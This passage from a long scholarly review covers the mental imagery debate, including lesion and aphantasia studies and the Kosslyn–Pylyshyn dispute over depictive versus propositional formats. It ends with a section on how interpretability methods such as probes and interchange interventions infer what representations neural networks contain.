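These cases show that describing an imagined scene can depend on the damaged areas, but they provide little evidence about early visual cortex. According to Spagna and colleagues, patients who neglect one side of their images usually have damage well beyond the occipital lobes, affecting frontal and parietal networks in the right hemisphere. The researchers suggest that these patients can form an image but cannot direct attention to its left side or keep that side in mind.

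Damage further forward, in the temporal lobes, can impair imagery more generally. Spagna and colleagues describe an architect who could easily picture buildings before a stroke but could hardly visualize anything afterwards, and had to rely on computer-aided design to see what he was working on. Unlike similar stroke patients who could still form images, he had damage both on the right side of the brain and in the left fusiform gyrus, close to the region from the meta-analysis. This supports the view that people need the fusiform region for imagery, although a single patient with damage on both sides cannot show which injury mattered.

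### Imagery without early visual cortex

Patients with damage to early visual cortex provide a more direct test of Kosslyn's theory. In 1992, Martha Farah and two colleagues studied a woman before and after surgeons removed one of her occipital lobes. They used Kosslyn's method, in which the subject imagines an object approaching until its image overflows. After the operation, her images overflowed at about half their previous width but at the same height. Kosslyn's theory predicts this, because each hemisphere covers the left or right half of the visual field, from top to bottom.

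The result suggests that the width of her images depended on the missing tissue. But the operation would also have narrowed her field of vision, and she decided for herself when an image overflowed. She might have reported how close a real object could come before it overflowed her narrowed field of vision, which would be an effect of tacit knowledge.

Damage to the occipital cortex can also cause total loss of sight, called cortical blindness. Farah notes that early case reports described many of these patients as unable to use imagery, even though their other mental abilities were relatively intact. This was one of the first signs that imagery might depend on visual areas. But many of these patients may also have had damage elsewhere, and later cases were evidence against this dependence. Spagna and colleagues cite several reports of patients who were cortically blind on both sides but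 could still form mental images, and others in which patients with occipital damage described their images as vivid.

If these patients really have no working early visual cortex, then some visual imagery is possible without it, though the missing areas may still contribute to imagery in other people. Dijkstra suggests that the patients can still form images, but without fine detail. Kosslyn reports unpublished results from a series of patients whose damage to area 17 made it harder to form sharp images in the affected part of the visual field. A person who pictures a familiar face well enough to describe it might still be unable to compare two sets of imagined stripes. Dijkstra calls for carefully controlled tests of how much detail such patients can imagine, because asking them whether their images are vivid cannot settle the question.

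## People who report no mental images

Some patients with damage to early visual cortex say they still have vivid mental images. Other people see normally but say they have no mental images, and some of them can count the windows in their home without picturing them. In 2015, the neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues named this lack of imagery aphantasia. Scientific American's *Many people don't see mental images* reports that Zeman became interested after meeting a man who lost the ability to form mental images after a minor heart procedure. When Zeman's team published the case in 2010, more than 20 people wrote to say that they had lacked imagery all their lives.

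Aphantasia is the reported absence of voluntary visual imagery. Some people with aphantasia dream in pictures, and some can imagine sounds. If people need a depictive image to rotate a figure mentally, and people with aphantasia can't form one, then people with aphantasia should fail at mental rotation. They mostly succeed. But they report only that they lack the experience of imagery, and a person might have a depictive representation without experiencing it. Their success therefore shows that people can do these tasks without experiencing imagery, but it shows that people can do them without a depictive representation only if people with aphantasia have none.

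### Scoring an absent experience

Researchers usually identify aphantasia with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire (VVIQ). People picture four scenes, such as a rising sun, and rate four aspects of each from 1 ("No image at all") to 5 ("Perfectly clear and as vivid as normal vision"). Total scores range from 16 to 80. Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, points out that researchers disagree about how low a score must be to count as aphantasia. Some require 16, while others accept anything up to 23, 25 or 32. Someone who rates half the items 1 and half 3 ("moderately clear and vivid") scores 32 and would count as having aphantasia in some studies.

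Estimates of how common aphantasia is depend heavily on the cutoff. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (Jin, Hsu and Li, 2024) cites a study in which 0.8 percent of people scored 16 and 3.9 percent scored 32 or less. In a large Japanese sample, only 0.07 percent scored 16. In another study, 8.9 percent of adults said they had aphantasia, but only 1.5 percent also had low scores.

The questionnaire also has the problem Richardson raised about vividness ratings, that one person's 1 may be another person's 2. Phillips reports that 30 percent of people who scored 16 in one study said elsewhere that they had occasional brief flashes of imagery. But differences in how people use the scale probably don't explain aphantasia as a whole. Phillips reports having no visual imagery but can imagine sounds quite vividly. People like this know what it is like to imagine a sound, so it would be odd if they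 misunderstood the question only when it was about vision.

### Rotation without reported images

Zeman's first patient, known as MX, took a mental rotation test. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* compares his results with those of ten people of similar age and occupation. He was as accurate as they were. Their response times rose with the angle, as is usual, but his rose only up to 40° and then stayed nearly flat until 160°. He said he had compared the angles between the objects, which would explain the flat stretch, because comparing angles doesn't require rotating anything. He also took almost 40 percent longer than the others, according to *What Is Mental Imagery Good For?*, a philosophy blog post.

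Phillips describes a later experiment in which MX judged tilted letters. His accuracy and pattern of response times matched those of other people. For normal letters, electrodes on his scalp picked up a signal that usually accompanies mental rotation, but for mirror-reversed letters they did not. MX may therefore have used rotation for some figures and another method for others.

In *An exploration into aphantasia* (Pounder, 2021), 20 people with aphantasia and 20 with typical imagery compared block figures. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or speed, though a comparison this small could miss a modest difference. Pounder, Jacob and colleagues (2022) published these and other results in *Only minimal differences between individuals with congenital aphantasia*. Phillips notes that they found slower rotation when they looked only at people who scored 16 on the questionnaire.

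Pounder also used a puzzle in which people work out the smallest number of moves needed to rearrange three colored balls. People with aphantasia were as accurate as the others but slower on the hardest problems, which took five or six moves. Pounder suggests that some of them used words or a bare spatial layout, which works well until there is too much to keep track of. Others solved the hardest problems at normal speed, so people with aphantasia may do the task in different ways.

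Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024), in *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia*, tested a larger group on two tasks. In one, people compared block figures, and in the other, they decided which hand of a human figure held a particular shape. People with aphantasia were slower but more accurate in both tasks. On the block figures, people with typical imagery made more mistakes when they answered faster, whereas the fastest people with aphantasia were also the most accurate.

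The two groups also reported different strategies. People with typical imagery mostly said they imagined the object turning, while people with aphantasia favored analytic rules. Nautilus' *When Logic Beats Imagination* (2024) gives an example: if the figure has its back to me, its right hand is on my right. Turning the figure to face the viewer reverses the side, and so does turning it upside down, which gives a complete rule:

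```
where the figure's right hand appears

                   upright     upside down
back to viewer     right       left
facing viewer      left        right
```

Someone who knows this table can answer without imagining any movement. Yet response times and errors rose linearly with the angle in both groups. If people with aphantasia were using rules, then people who rotate nothing can also produce the linear increase that Shepard and Metzler took as a sign of mental rotation, perhaps because matching parts are harder to find when the figures' orientations differ more. But people who favored rules may not all have used them on every trial, and those who rotated some of the figures could have produced part of the slope.

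### Remembering scenes and stripes

In 2021, Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues asked people to study photographs of scenes and then draw them from memory. People with aphantasia drew fewer objects, with less detail and color, and added more written labels. But they placed and sized the objects as accurately as other people did, and recognized the photographs just as well afterwards.

Phillips warns against concluding that the people who reported no mental images had stored less. They also drew fewer objects that had never been in the scene, so they may just have been unwilling to draw anything they were unsure of. Their good recognition scores fit this explanation, although people can recognize a picture they can't recall in detail. This reluctance doesn't as easily explain why their drawings used less color.

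Experiments with shorter delays found smaller differences. In 2021, Rebecca Keogh and colleagues showed people a patch of tilted stripes for at least a second and later tested their memory of the tilt. People with aphantasia did as well as others, but without the usual advantage for vertical and horizontal stripes. They may have remembered a label such as "two o'clock", which works equally well for any angle. To prevent such labeling, Knight and colleagues (2022) showed the stripes for only a quarter of a second, covered them with another pattern and waited nine seconds. Even people who scored 16 on the questionnaire performed normally. Verbal labels are therefore unlikely to account for all of their success, though they could still have used a nonverbal description.

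### Rivalry and the size of the pupil

In 2018, Keogh and Joel Pearson used the rivalry method and found that imagining one of the two patterns did not make people with aphantasia more likely to see it in the display that followed.

Pupil size is another measure of imagery that does not depend on people's own ratings. Pupils shrink in bright light, and most people's also shrink a little when they imagine something bright. In *The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia*, people looked at one or four bright or dark triangles for five seconds, saw a blank screen for eight seconds, and then imagined the triangles. The 42 people with typical imagery had smaller pupils when they imagined bright triangles than when they imagined dark ones. The difference was larger in people whose imagery had a stronger effect on rivalry (r = 0.62 for single triangles).

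The 18 people with aphantasia had normal pupil responses to the triangles they saw, but their pupils were about the same size whether they tried to imagine bright triangles or dark ones. Eleven of the 18 showed no difference in the expected direction, compared with four of the 42 people in the comparison group. They seem to have been trying, because their pupils widened when they had four triangles to imagine instead of one, as pupils do during mental effort.

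The evidence that they had no response at all is only moderate, about three to one by the researchers' calculation. The researchers also limited the aphantasia group to people who had both a low questionnaire score and little rivalry bias, so the result may not apply to everyone who reports having no imagery.

These measures are a problem for Pylyshyn's null hypothesis that imagery differs from other thinking only in being about how things look. People with aphantasia were presumably also thinking about the bright triangles, which they had seen seconds earlier. If thinking about brightness were enough to shrink the pupils, theirs should have shrunk too. Typical imagery therefore seems to involve something more, but pupil size does not show whether that is a picture.

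### Rules, layouts or hidden pictures

The simplest explanation of normal performance is that people with aphantasia use descriptions and rules instead of images. The strategies they report support this, as does some evidence from interference. MX remembered positions in a grid less well when he had to keep repeating "the", but not when he had to tap out a pattern. Most people show the reverse. The explanation works less well for the briefly shown stripes and for the sign of rotation in MX's brain activity.

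Phillips proposes instead that people with aphantasia usually lack object imagery but keep spatial imagery. Object imagery represents how things look, including their color and brightness. Spatial imagery represents where things are, their shape and how they move, and it can draw on touch or movement as well as sight. A person can mentally rotate a figure or remember a tilt with spatial imagery alone, but pupils should respond only to imagined brightness, which is part of object imagery. The questionnaire asks how imagined scenes look, so it would miss spatial imagery.

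Independent evidence supports this division. On questionnaires that ask about both kinds of imagery, people with aphantasia rate their spatial imagery at least as highly as other people do. Brain damage can also affect the two separately. In 1988, Martha Farah and her colleagues described a patient who could rotate figures and scan imagined maps normally but had great difficulty recalling the colors of things or the shapes of animals' tails. Another patient showed the opposite pattern.

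Phillips's proposal fits more of the results than the others do, partly because he counts so much as spatial imagery, from abstract layouts to imagined hand movements. His explanation of the rivalry results is also incomplete. He attributes the missing bias to a lack of color imagery, since one pattern was red and the other green. But Pearson and colleagues had found that the bias in typical imagers also depends on the angle of the stripes, which spatial imagery should represent. Phillips could answer that spatial imagery is too abstract to influence early vision.

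Nanay (2020), in *Unconscious mental imagery*, suggests that at least some people with aphantasia form images without being aware of them. This would explain why they succeed at the tasks and sincerely deny having images. It does not explain why these images don't affect rivalry or the pupils, since neither effect should require awareness. Nanay answers that voluntary images don't influence rivalry in people with aphantasia, but Phillips objects that this merely restates the result, since voluntary images do influence it in everyone else.

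### Decoding what people try to imagine

Brain scans might reveal unconscious images. In *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scanned people while they looked at patterns and while they tried to imagine them. A program identified what people were trying to imagine from activity in primary visual cortex, and it was equally accurate for people with and without aphantasia. *Mind blindness decoded* (2025), a news release from UNSW, where some of the researchers work, explains the result by saying that any images people with aphantasia produce remain unconscious.

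But the activity differed in two ways. In people with typical imagery, a program that had learned to recognize seen patterns could also recognize imagined ones. In people with aphantasia, it could not. Made-up figures for three small blocks of brain tissue show how this can happen even though the information is present:

```
                               block 1   block 2   block 3
seeing vertical stripes           8         2         5
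seeing horizontal stripes         2         8         5
trying to imagine vertical        5         5         7
trying to imagine horizontal      5         5         3
```

A program trained on people's attempts to imagine stripes can use block 3 to tell the two attempts apart, but one trained on seeing can't, because it relies on blocks 1 and 2, which are the same for both attempts.

The second difference was that, in people with aphantasia, the informative activity was on the same side of the brain as the pattern they were trying to imagine, whereas seeing a pattern activates the opposite side. Phillips describes the activity as spread over both sides. Either way, it doesn't follow the map of the visual field as Kosslyn's theory requires, so it is poor evidence for a hidden picture of the kind he proposed.

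Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, replied that the activity Chang and colleagues found should not count as unconscious imagery, because it lacks the resemblance to perception that normally goes with imagery. The dispute is partly about the definition of imagery. The activity clearly carries information about a pattern, but if "imagery" means a representation like the one people have when they see, Scholz and colleagues are right that Chang and colleagues did not find it.

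Later results have not settled the matter. Hong and Yoon (2026), in *Aphantasia*, scanned four people, three of them with aphantasia, and could decode the angle of stripes that each person saw, remembered or imagined. They concluded that aphantasia may disrupt the experience but not the underlying representation. But decoding the angle does not answer the objection from Scholz and colleagues, which concerns whether the patterns for seeing and imagining match. The participants may also have done the memory and imagery tasks in much the same way, by keeping an angle in mind.

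Giulia Cabbai and colleagues got a different result with sounds. When people with aphantasia just listened to a dog barking, activity in their visual cortex carried information about what they heard. When they tried to picture the source of the sound, the program could no longer identify it. In the *Nature* article that Scientific American republished, Cabbai says aphantasia might involve two problems, one with producing images at will and one with experiencing them.

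Lorenzatti (2026), in *What is aphantasia?*, compared the main explanations with five brain studies. The differences between groups were enough to reject the ideas that people with aphantasia only describe their experience differently or introspect badly. Lorenzatti considered it plausible that they have images they cannot access, but thought the evidence somewhat favored the view that they have none.

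People may still use the information that researchers decode from their brains, even if they don't describe it as an image. In *Working memory signals in early visual cortex*, researchers could reconstruct remembered patterns equally well from the brain activity of strong and weak imagers. In both groups, better reconstructions were associated with more precise memory. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the activity is less likely to be useless in people with aphantasia.

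### Different routes to the same answer

Anderson argued that a system could reproduce the behavior of people who use mental pictures without having any itself. People with aphantasia are probably the closest real example. They get the right answers on imagery tasks, and their response times can rise with the angle of rotation as other people's do, even though many of them report using rules. Anyone who saw only those results could easily conclude that both groups were turning pictures in their heads.

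The match is not exact, however. Kay and colleagues found differences in speed, accuracy and how the two were related, and MX's flat response times revealed his method. Behavior can therefore reveal that people are using different processes, which Anderson never denied. It reveals less about format, because a person could compare the angles of two figures using either an array or a list of propositions. In most rotation tasks, both figures stay on the screen, so someone who checks angles may need to hold very little in mind.

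Success without mental images also does not show how typical imagers do the same tasks. If Phillips is right, both groups may rotate figures with the same spatial representation, and the pictures that typical imagers experience may contribute little. If people with aphantasia use rules instead, typical imagers could still be rotating something depictive. The strategies that people reported to Kay and colleagues favor the use of rules for block figures, while MX's brain activity favors a shared spatial representation for letters.

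## Whether brain data ended the debate

If people can reach the same answers in different ways, brain data might show which way they use. By 1994, Kosslyn thought such data had resolved the imagery debate. Slezak (2002) replied in *What Happened to the Imagery Debate?* that there had been no progress. Pearson and Kosslyn (2015) again declared the debate over in *The heterogeneity of mental representation*.

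### A claim about the number of formats

Pearson and Kosslyn asked whether the mind stores all its information in propositional representations. They concluded that people can also use at least one other format, depictive representation. They suggested that researchers should now identify all the formats.

This is much weaker than saying that images are pictures in the brain. The table separates four claims that are easy to confuse.

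| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Every mental representation is propositional | One representation in another format |
| People can use at least one depictive representation | Proof that they never use one |
| Visual mental images are depictive | Visual images in some other format |
| Visual images are pictures on the surface of the brain, which people inspect to answer questions | Images without such pictures, or pictures that play no part in the answers |

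Pearson and Kosslyn rejected the claim in the top row and defended the one below it. Patients who have vivid images without a working early visual cortex are a problem for the view that all visual images are pictures in that area, but not for Pearson and Kosslyn's claim, because other people might still use the area. In the same year, however, Pearson and Kosslyn made a stronger claim with two coauthors in *Mental Imagery: Functional Mechanisms and Clinical Applications*, writing that research supports the view that visual imagery is depictive and works like weak perception.

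The core of their case is an argument that Kosslyn had set out in 2005:

```
1. When people see, early visual cortex holds depictive representations.
2. Early visual cortex also does some of the work when people imagine.
3. So imagery does not rely only on the kind of representation
   that underlies language.
```

*Topographical representations of mental images in primary visual cortex*, the paper on image size, had already reached this conclusion in 1995, saying that imagery involves depictive representations, "not solely language-like descriptions". But the evidence for the second step was much better by 2015. Researchers had decoded the lines and edges of imagined pictures from early visual cortex, and had made imagery worse by stimulating that area.

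The argument also assumes that early visual cortex represents things the same way during imagery and perception. Pace et al. later concluded that the brain uses "categorically different mechanisms" for the two. Different mechanisms could still produce the same format, but imagery theorists can no longer assume that they do.

### Pylyshyn's objections

Pylyshyn had rejected this kind of argument long before 2015. In *Is the "imagery debate" over?*, an essay in honor of the psychologist Jacques Mehler, he saw little reason to expect neuroscience to settle disputes between psychological theories. He explained his reasons in detail in 2002.

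Pylyshyn accepted that imagery involves the visual system in some way. But the visual system could take part in both seeing and imagining without producing anything picture-like. The physical layout of a representation also does not reveal its format. A computer can store a photograph as a JPEG file, whose arrangement in memory usually looks nothing like the photograph.

He therefore asked whether the activity was the right kind to explain people's behavior. His main example was the finding that small and large images produce activity at different points on the map. According to Kosslyn, people find details such as a rabbit's ears faster in a large image because it takes up more of the display. To support this, the scans would have to show that a larger image activates a larger area. They showed only that the activity is further forward in the brain, which would not make the details easier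 to find.

This criticism of the experiment is fair, but it is weaker against the theory. If a large image spreads outward from the center of the map, subtracting the activity for a small image should leave a peak further forward, as the researchers found. Their result is consistent with a larger active area but does not show that there was one.

Pylyshyn also listed ways in which mental images differ from anything displayed on early visual cortex. The cortical map is flat, but people get similar results when they scan imagined scenes in depth. An afterimage looks larger against a distant wall than against a near one (Emmert's law), but an imagined object does not. Images formed from descriptions do not reverse spontaneously, as the Necker cube does, or produce visual illusions. People looking at nine letters in a three-by-three square can read them in any order, but people imagining the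 square find it very hard to read the diagonal from bottom left to top right.

Kosslyn, Giorgio Ganis and William Thompson answered in 2003 that the map is only one part of a larger system, in which the parietal lobes contribute information about depth. They said images are harder to reinterpret than pictures because they fade quickly. They also argued that Emmert's law depends on processes driven by signals from the eyes, whereas imagery relies mainly on signals travelling the other way. Pylyshyn objected that they were choosing which effects to count, since they had cited people's greater difficulty with imagined diagonal stripes as evidence for depiction, and that, like Emmert's law, is a low-level visual effect.

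The answers about depth and fading are reasonable, but they leave less for the map to explain. Pylyshyn had warned that a theorist who keeps adding such assumptions may end up with a display that explains nothing. Still, Pearson and Kosslyn's later claim requires only that the map do some of the explaining.

The two sides also disagreed about how literally to take the word "map". Pylyshyn quotes Michel Denis and Kosslyn as saying in 1999 that nobody had claimed images have spatial extent. Four years later, Kosslyn, Ganis and Thompson wrote that the cortical maps literally use space to represent space. The earlier statement may have referred only to the original theory, but the change fits Pylyshyn's older complaint that imagery theorists switch between a real surface and a functional one.

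### What would identify the format

In 1994, Kosslyn and Ochsner proposed part of a standard for judging whether images are depictive. Activity in map-like areas during imagery would be evidence that they are, and stronger evidence if the spatial properties of the imagined pattern directly influenced the pattern of activity. Pylyshyn's objections add two requirements, that people use the activity and that its layout affects how they use it. If both are met, disturbing one part of the layout should damage the corresponding part of the image, whatever the person is imagining there.

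Good evidence supports the layout. Dijkstra describes a 2004 study in which people imagined bow-tie shapes. Horizontal ones activated the part of the map for the horizontal midline of the visual field, and vertical ones activated the part for the vertical midline. The reconstructions of imagined letters are also evidence for this layout.

It is less clear what the neurons are doing. Koenig-Robert, Pace and Pearson (2026), in *Spiking the Mind*, point out that scans measure neural activity only indirectly, and that nobody has yet recorded neurons firing in human early visual cortex during imagery. The connections that run back to this area mostly adjust the firing of neurons that are already active. The researchers therefore propose that imagery reshapes spontaneous activity there without making the neurons for the imagined features fire much more. Such a pattern could still be depictive,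 just as a person can draw on a dusty window by wiping dust away. But the pattern would be weak, and they think this would explain why mental images are less vivid than perceptions.

The evidence that people use the layout is much weaker. Kosslyn, Ganis and Thompson noted that stimulating neighboring points in the occipital cortex makes people see flashes in neighboring parts of the visual field. The rest of the brain evidently treats a place on the map as a place in the world, at least in perception. But stimulating each neuron would presumably produce the same flash even if a surgeon could shuffle the neurons while keeping their connections, as one could with the processors in Funt's program. Distance on the map can explain behavior only if some mental operation takes longer, or goes wrong more often, when it has to cross more of the map.

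Scanning is the obvious candidate, but it does not fit early visual cortex, because the map devotes so much space to the center of the visual field. Suppose, to simplify, that each doubling of the distance from the center takes up another 10 millimeters of cortex:

```
distance from center of image    2°     4°     8°    16°
position on the cortex           0     10     20     30 mm
```

At a steady speed across the cortex, going from 2° to 4° would take as long as going from 8° to 16°, which is four times as far in the image. But people's scanning times increase linearly with distance in the image. A theorist could assume that people slow down toward the edge of the map by exactly the right amount, but then that assumption would explain the linear increase, rather than the map. Borst and Kosslyn's suggestion that people scan in the parietal lobe, which also contains a map of space, avoids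 this problem. Researchers would then have to show that scanning times follow distances on the parietal map.

The disruption experiments have a similar weakness. Magnetic stimulation of area 17 made people worse at comparing imagined stripes, but the experiment did not test whether disturbing one spot damages one part of an image. The case of the woman who lost an occipital lobe comes closer to testing this, but her narrower images may reflect tacit knowledge. Pylyshyn points out that she had nearly a year after the operation to learn how the world now looked to her.

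A better test would disrupt a small patch of the map while people answered questions that have right answers about details in different parts of an image. If people consult the map, they should do worse only on the details that fall on the patch. Shifting the image to one side should then change which details they do worse on.

Even after such a result, a critic could say that the brain stores a list of propositions such as FILLED(3, 1) and keeps each one at the matching place on the map. If neighboring entries stand for neighboring places, and the processes that read the list depend on this arrangement, the list also meets Kosslyn's definition of a depiction, so the two sides would be disagreeing about what to call it.

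### Anderson's standard

Anderson had asked only for a grid of activity matching the object, though he would not have accepted less direct evidence. In 1982, researchers found something very like this grid for perception. As Pylyshyn recounts, they trained macaques to stare at the center of a pattern of flashing lights and injected them with a radioactive tracer that active tissue absorbs. When they examined the animals' brains, the tracer in primary visual cortex formed a pattern that corresponded closely to the lights.

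The reconstructed letters are the nearest equivalent in imagery to the macaque result. They are less direct, because researchers have to calculate them from many weak signals, but they are much closer to what Anderson had in mind than the hemispheric differences he dismissed in 1978.

Pylyshyn would not have accepted even a perfect match. He wrote that the problems for the picture theory would remain "even if real colored stereo pictures were found on the visual cortex". People have known since Descartes that there is an image on the retina, and this has not explained how vision works. Anderson's reasoning supports Pylyshyn. If we can't predict behavior from a representation without knowing the processes that use it, then finding a picture on the cortex supplies only half of the explanation. Such a picture would be strong evidence that the brain contains a depictive representation, but people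 might still answer questions about an imagined map by consulting something else.

### Why researchers moved on

New data only partly explain why many researchers stopped arguing about format. Dijkstra recalls that brain imaging promised "knock-out evidence" for depiction, yet more than three decades after the first scans, researchers still disagree about the role of early visual cortex. Dijkstra thinks the evidence is consistent with a depictive view, at least for images with fine detail.

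The imagery theorists had already stated almost the same thesis in 1995, so they did not end the dispute by weakening it either. The opposing thesis changed more. By 2002 Pylyshyn defended it only as a null hypothesis, so Pearson and Kosslyn were refuting a view that its best-known defender no longer fully held. His narrower complaint was that nobody had shown that people think by inspecting a depiction. That was harder to answer, and Pearson and Kosslyn did not need to answer it to support their claim about the number of formats.

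Interest has also shifted away from format. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats the format debate as part of an earlier phase of research and gives more attention to aphantasia, what imagery is for, and how far it overlaps with perception. The old question has not entirely disappeared, though, because the dispute over whether people with aphantasia have unconscious images is partly about what counts as an image.

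The philosopher Bence Nanay, who revised the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mental imagery in January 2026, doubts that the debate was substantive. He cites a 2003 survey in which philosophers and psychologists with vivid imagery tended to think that imagery is pictorial, while those with less vivid imagery tended to think that it is propositional. This is a good reason to distrust researchers' intuitions about format, but it doesn't show that the question has no answer.

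By one common criterion, a representation is iconic, or picture-like, if it represents magnitudes by means of magnitudes. Nanay argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that mental imagery clearly meets this criterion, because a roughly triangular pattern of activity appears in primary visual cortex when someone visualizes a triangle.

This conclusion depends heavily on Nanay's definition of imagery as perceptual representation that sensory input does not directly trigger. On this definition, a triangle in primary visual cortex with no triangle on the retina counts as imagery even if the person experiences nothing. If perception is iconic, imagery in this sense should be too. Nanay's criterion for iconic format is also easier to meet than Kosslyn's definition of depiction. A neuron that fires faster when someone imagines a brighter light represents one magnitude by another, but no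 part of its firing stands for a part of the light. The temporal-lobe neurons that Wadia and colleagues recorded arguably meet the criterion as well, since their firing rises along an axis, but their code is not depictive.

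## Inferring the representations inside AI systems

Anderson could not observe the internal states his proof was about, but researchers can observe those of artificial neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units, each of which produces a number called its activation. Researchers can read every activation, and they can rerun the network with any of them changed partway through the computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) asks what would remain to be explained if scientists had this kind of access to brains. It points out that they already have it for artificial networks, up to the limits of computing power.

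This access shows which numbers a network contains, but not what the numbers stand for. Part of Anderson's problem therefore returns.

### Two networks with the same behavior

The simplest example is a network with two layers of weights. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W1, which gives the activations of the hidden layer. The second multiplies those activations by a matrix W2, which gives the output. If A is any matrix whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo, then

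```
W2 · W1 = (W2 · A⁻¹) · (A · W1)
```

because A⁻¹ and A cancel. The right-hand side describes a different network that gives the same output for every input.

The two networks below both calculate the sum and the difference of two numbers. The second is derived from the first using the matrix A with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

```
                 network 1     network 2
W1                1   0         1   1
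                  0   1         0   1
W2                1   1         1   0
                  1  −1         1  −2

input             (3, 1)        (3, 1)
hidden layer      (3, 1)        (4, 1)
output            (4, 2)        (4, 2)
```

Network 1 copies the two numbers into its hidden layer and does the arithmetic afterwards. Network 2 computes the sum in its hidden layer, then finds the difference by subtracting the second number from the sum twice.

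The matrix A corresponds to the mapping f in Anderson's proof. If network 1 had another matrix T between its two layers, network 2 would need A · T · A⁻¹, which has the same form as f(T(f⁻¹(x))). Unlike Anderson's general mimic, network 2 never translates its states back into the original format. W2 · A⁻¹ is a single matrix, so network 2 goes straight from (4, 1) to the output. It takes the same number of steps as network 1, so we don't have to assume that it works faster.

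The example shows only that the output doesn't determine the hidden layer. Both hidden layers are pairs of numbers, not a picture and a description. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out how much the hidden layer of a two-layer linear network can vary without changing the output. In one example, a network learned where each of a set of items belonged in a hierarchy. The researchers could choose weights that made the items' hidden activations form the shape of an elephant without changing any of the network's answers.

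This is a problem for a common way of comparing brains and networks, in which researchers measure how similar the activity is for each pair of inputs. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce hidden activations at right angles in network 1 but at 45° in network 2. A researcher who compared only these similarities might conclude that the networks do different things.

Braun and colleagues then asked what would force the hidden layer to reflect the task. Good performance on new data would not, and neither would resistance to noise in the input, because both depend only on the product of W2 and W1. Resistance to noise in the weights would. With suitably scaled noise, the extra error grows with

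```
sum of squared hidden activations + sum of squared weights in W2
```

For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), this sum is 2 + 4 = 6 in network 1 and 3 + 6 = 9 in network 2, so noise in the weights harms network 2 more. The lowest possible value is about 5.7. Networks that reach it can differ only by a rotation or reflection of their hidden activations for these inputs, so the similarities between those activations are the same in all of them.

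Training may favor networks of this kind, since it often leads to small weights, but Braun and colleagues regard this as a bias of particular systems rather than a general principle. They also rearranged the hidden activations of a nonlinear network that recognizes handwritten digits, so that its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing how it classified the training images.

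### One skull, two networks

A single matrix turns network 1's hidden layer into network 2's. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two other networks that seem to differ more deeply. Each takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its color, so drawing every pixel shows the network's whole behavior. Drawing one unit's activation at every pixel shows what that unit contributes.

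The first network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then trained a second network with the same layers but random starting weights until it drew an effectively identical skull. They trained it by gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce error.

In the bred network, the left-right symmetry of the skull appears in the early layers. A unit can produce this symmetry by computing a bell curve of the horizontal position, which has the same value at equal distances left and right of center. The trained network contains an irregular patchwork, and the two sides match only in the final image. When the researchers varied single weights in the bred network, the mouth opened or an eye seemed to wink. Varying weights in the trained network distorted the skull in ways that made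 no sense.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because separate parts do work that one part could do, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect each other. They suspect that large AI models have the same problem.

The trained network might contain the same orderly features in different coordinates, just as network 2 contains the numbers from network 1. To test this, the researchers looked at the activations in other coordinates and varied many weights at once in random directions. The disorder remained, so a simple change of coordinates is unlikely to explain it, though this doesn't rule out a more complicated one.

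The case for large models is much weaker. The trained network learned a single image, while language models learn from enormous amounts of varied text. In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-3, an early language model, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials but got a similar sum about chickens, ducks and geese wrong in three trials. An error like this could have many causes.

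More behavioral tests would not distinguish the skull networks, since they already produce the same image in full, but changing their weights reveals the difference. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this more generally. Representations with equivalent outputs can respond differently to interventions, so testing with interventions leaves fewer equivalent candidates.

### Probes and interventions

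Researchers often use a probe to find out whether a network contains a particular piece of information. They record the network's activations for many inputs, then train a small program, the probe, to predict some feature of the input from those activations. In network 2, for example, no hidden unit holds the first input number, but a probe can recover it by subtracting one activation from the other (4 − 1 = 3).

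Like decoding a brain scan, probing a network can reveal information without showing that the system uses it. Braun and colleagues describe how someone can add a hidden unit with any incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero. If the unit copies the first input number, a probe can read that number perfectly, even though nothing later in the network depends on the unit.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information in its activations by changing them. Suppose a language model correctly adds 38 and 25 to get 63, and the hypothesis is that some part of its activations records whether to carry a one. They run the model on 11 + 12, where there is nothing to carry, and copy that part of the activations into the run on 38 + 25. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer 53. They repeat this with many pairs of sums, and the interchange intervention accuracy is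 how often the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), several other popular methods build on the same logic of intervention.

Geiger and colleagues give three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something: the part contains information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the part can be wrong. A probe tests the first condition. The swap tests the second and also shows what an error would look like, since the model gives the answer that would be right if there were nothing to carry.

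In one task from psychology, a person or animal sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural method is to judge each pair separately and then compare the judgments. In 2024, Geiger and coworkers tested whether a network trained on the task worked this way. They found no groups of units that corresponded to the separate judgments. But after they rotated the coordinates of the hidden layer, they could swap part of it between runs and get the results the method predicts. Such swaps give much better evidence about the network's internal steps than correct answers or response times could.

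### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation may pass such tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could check nearly every candidate explanation. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three units each computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

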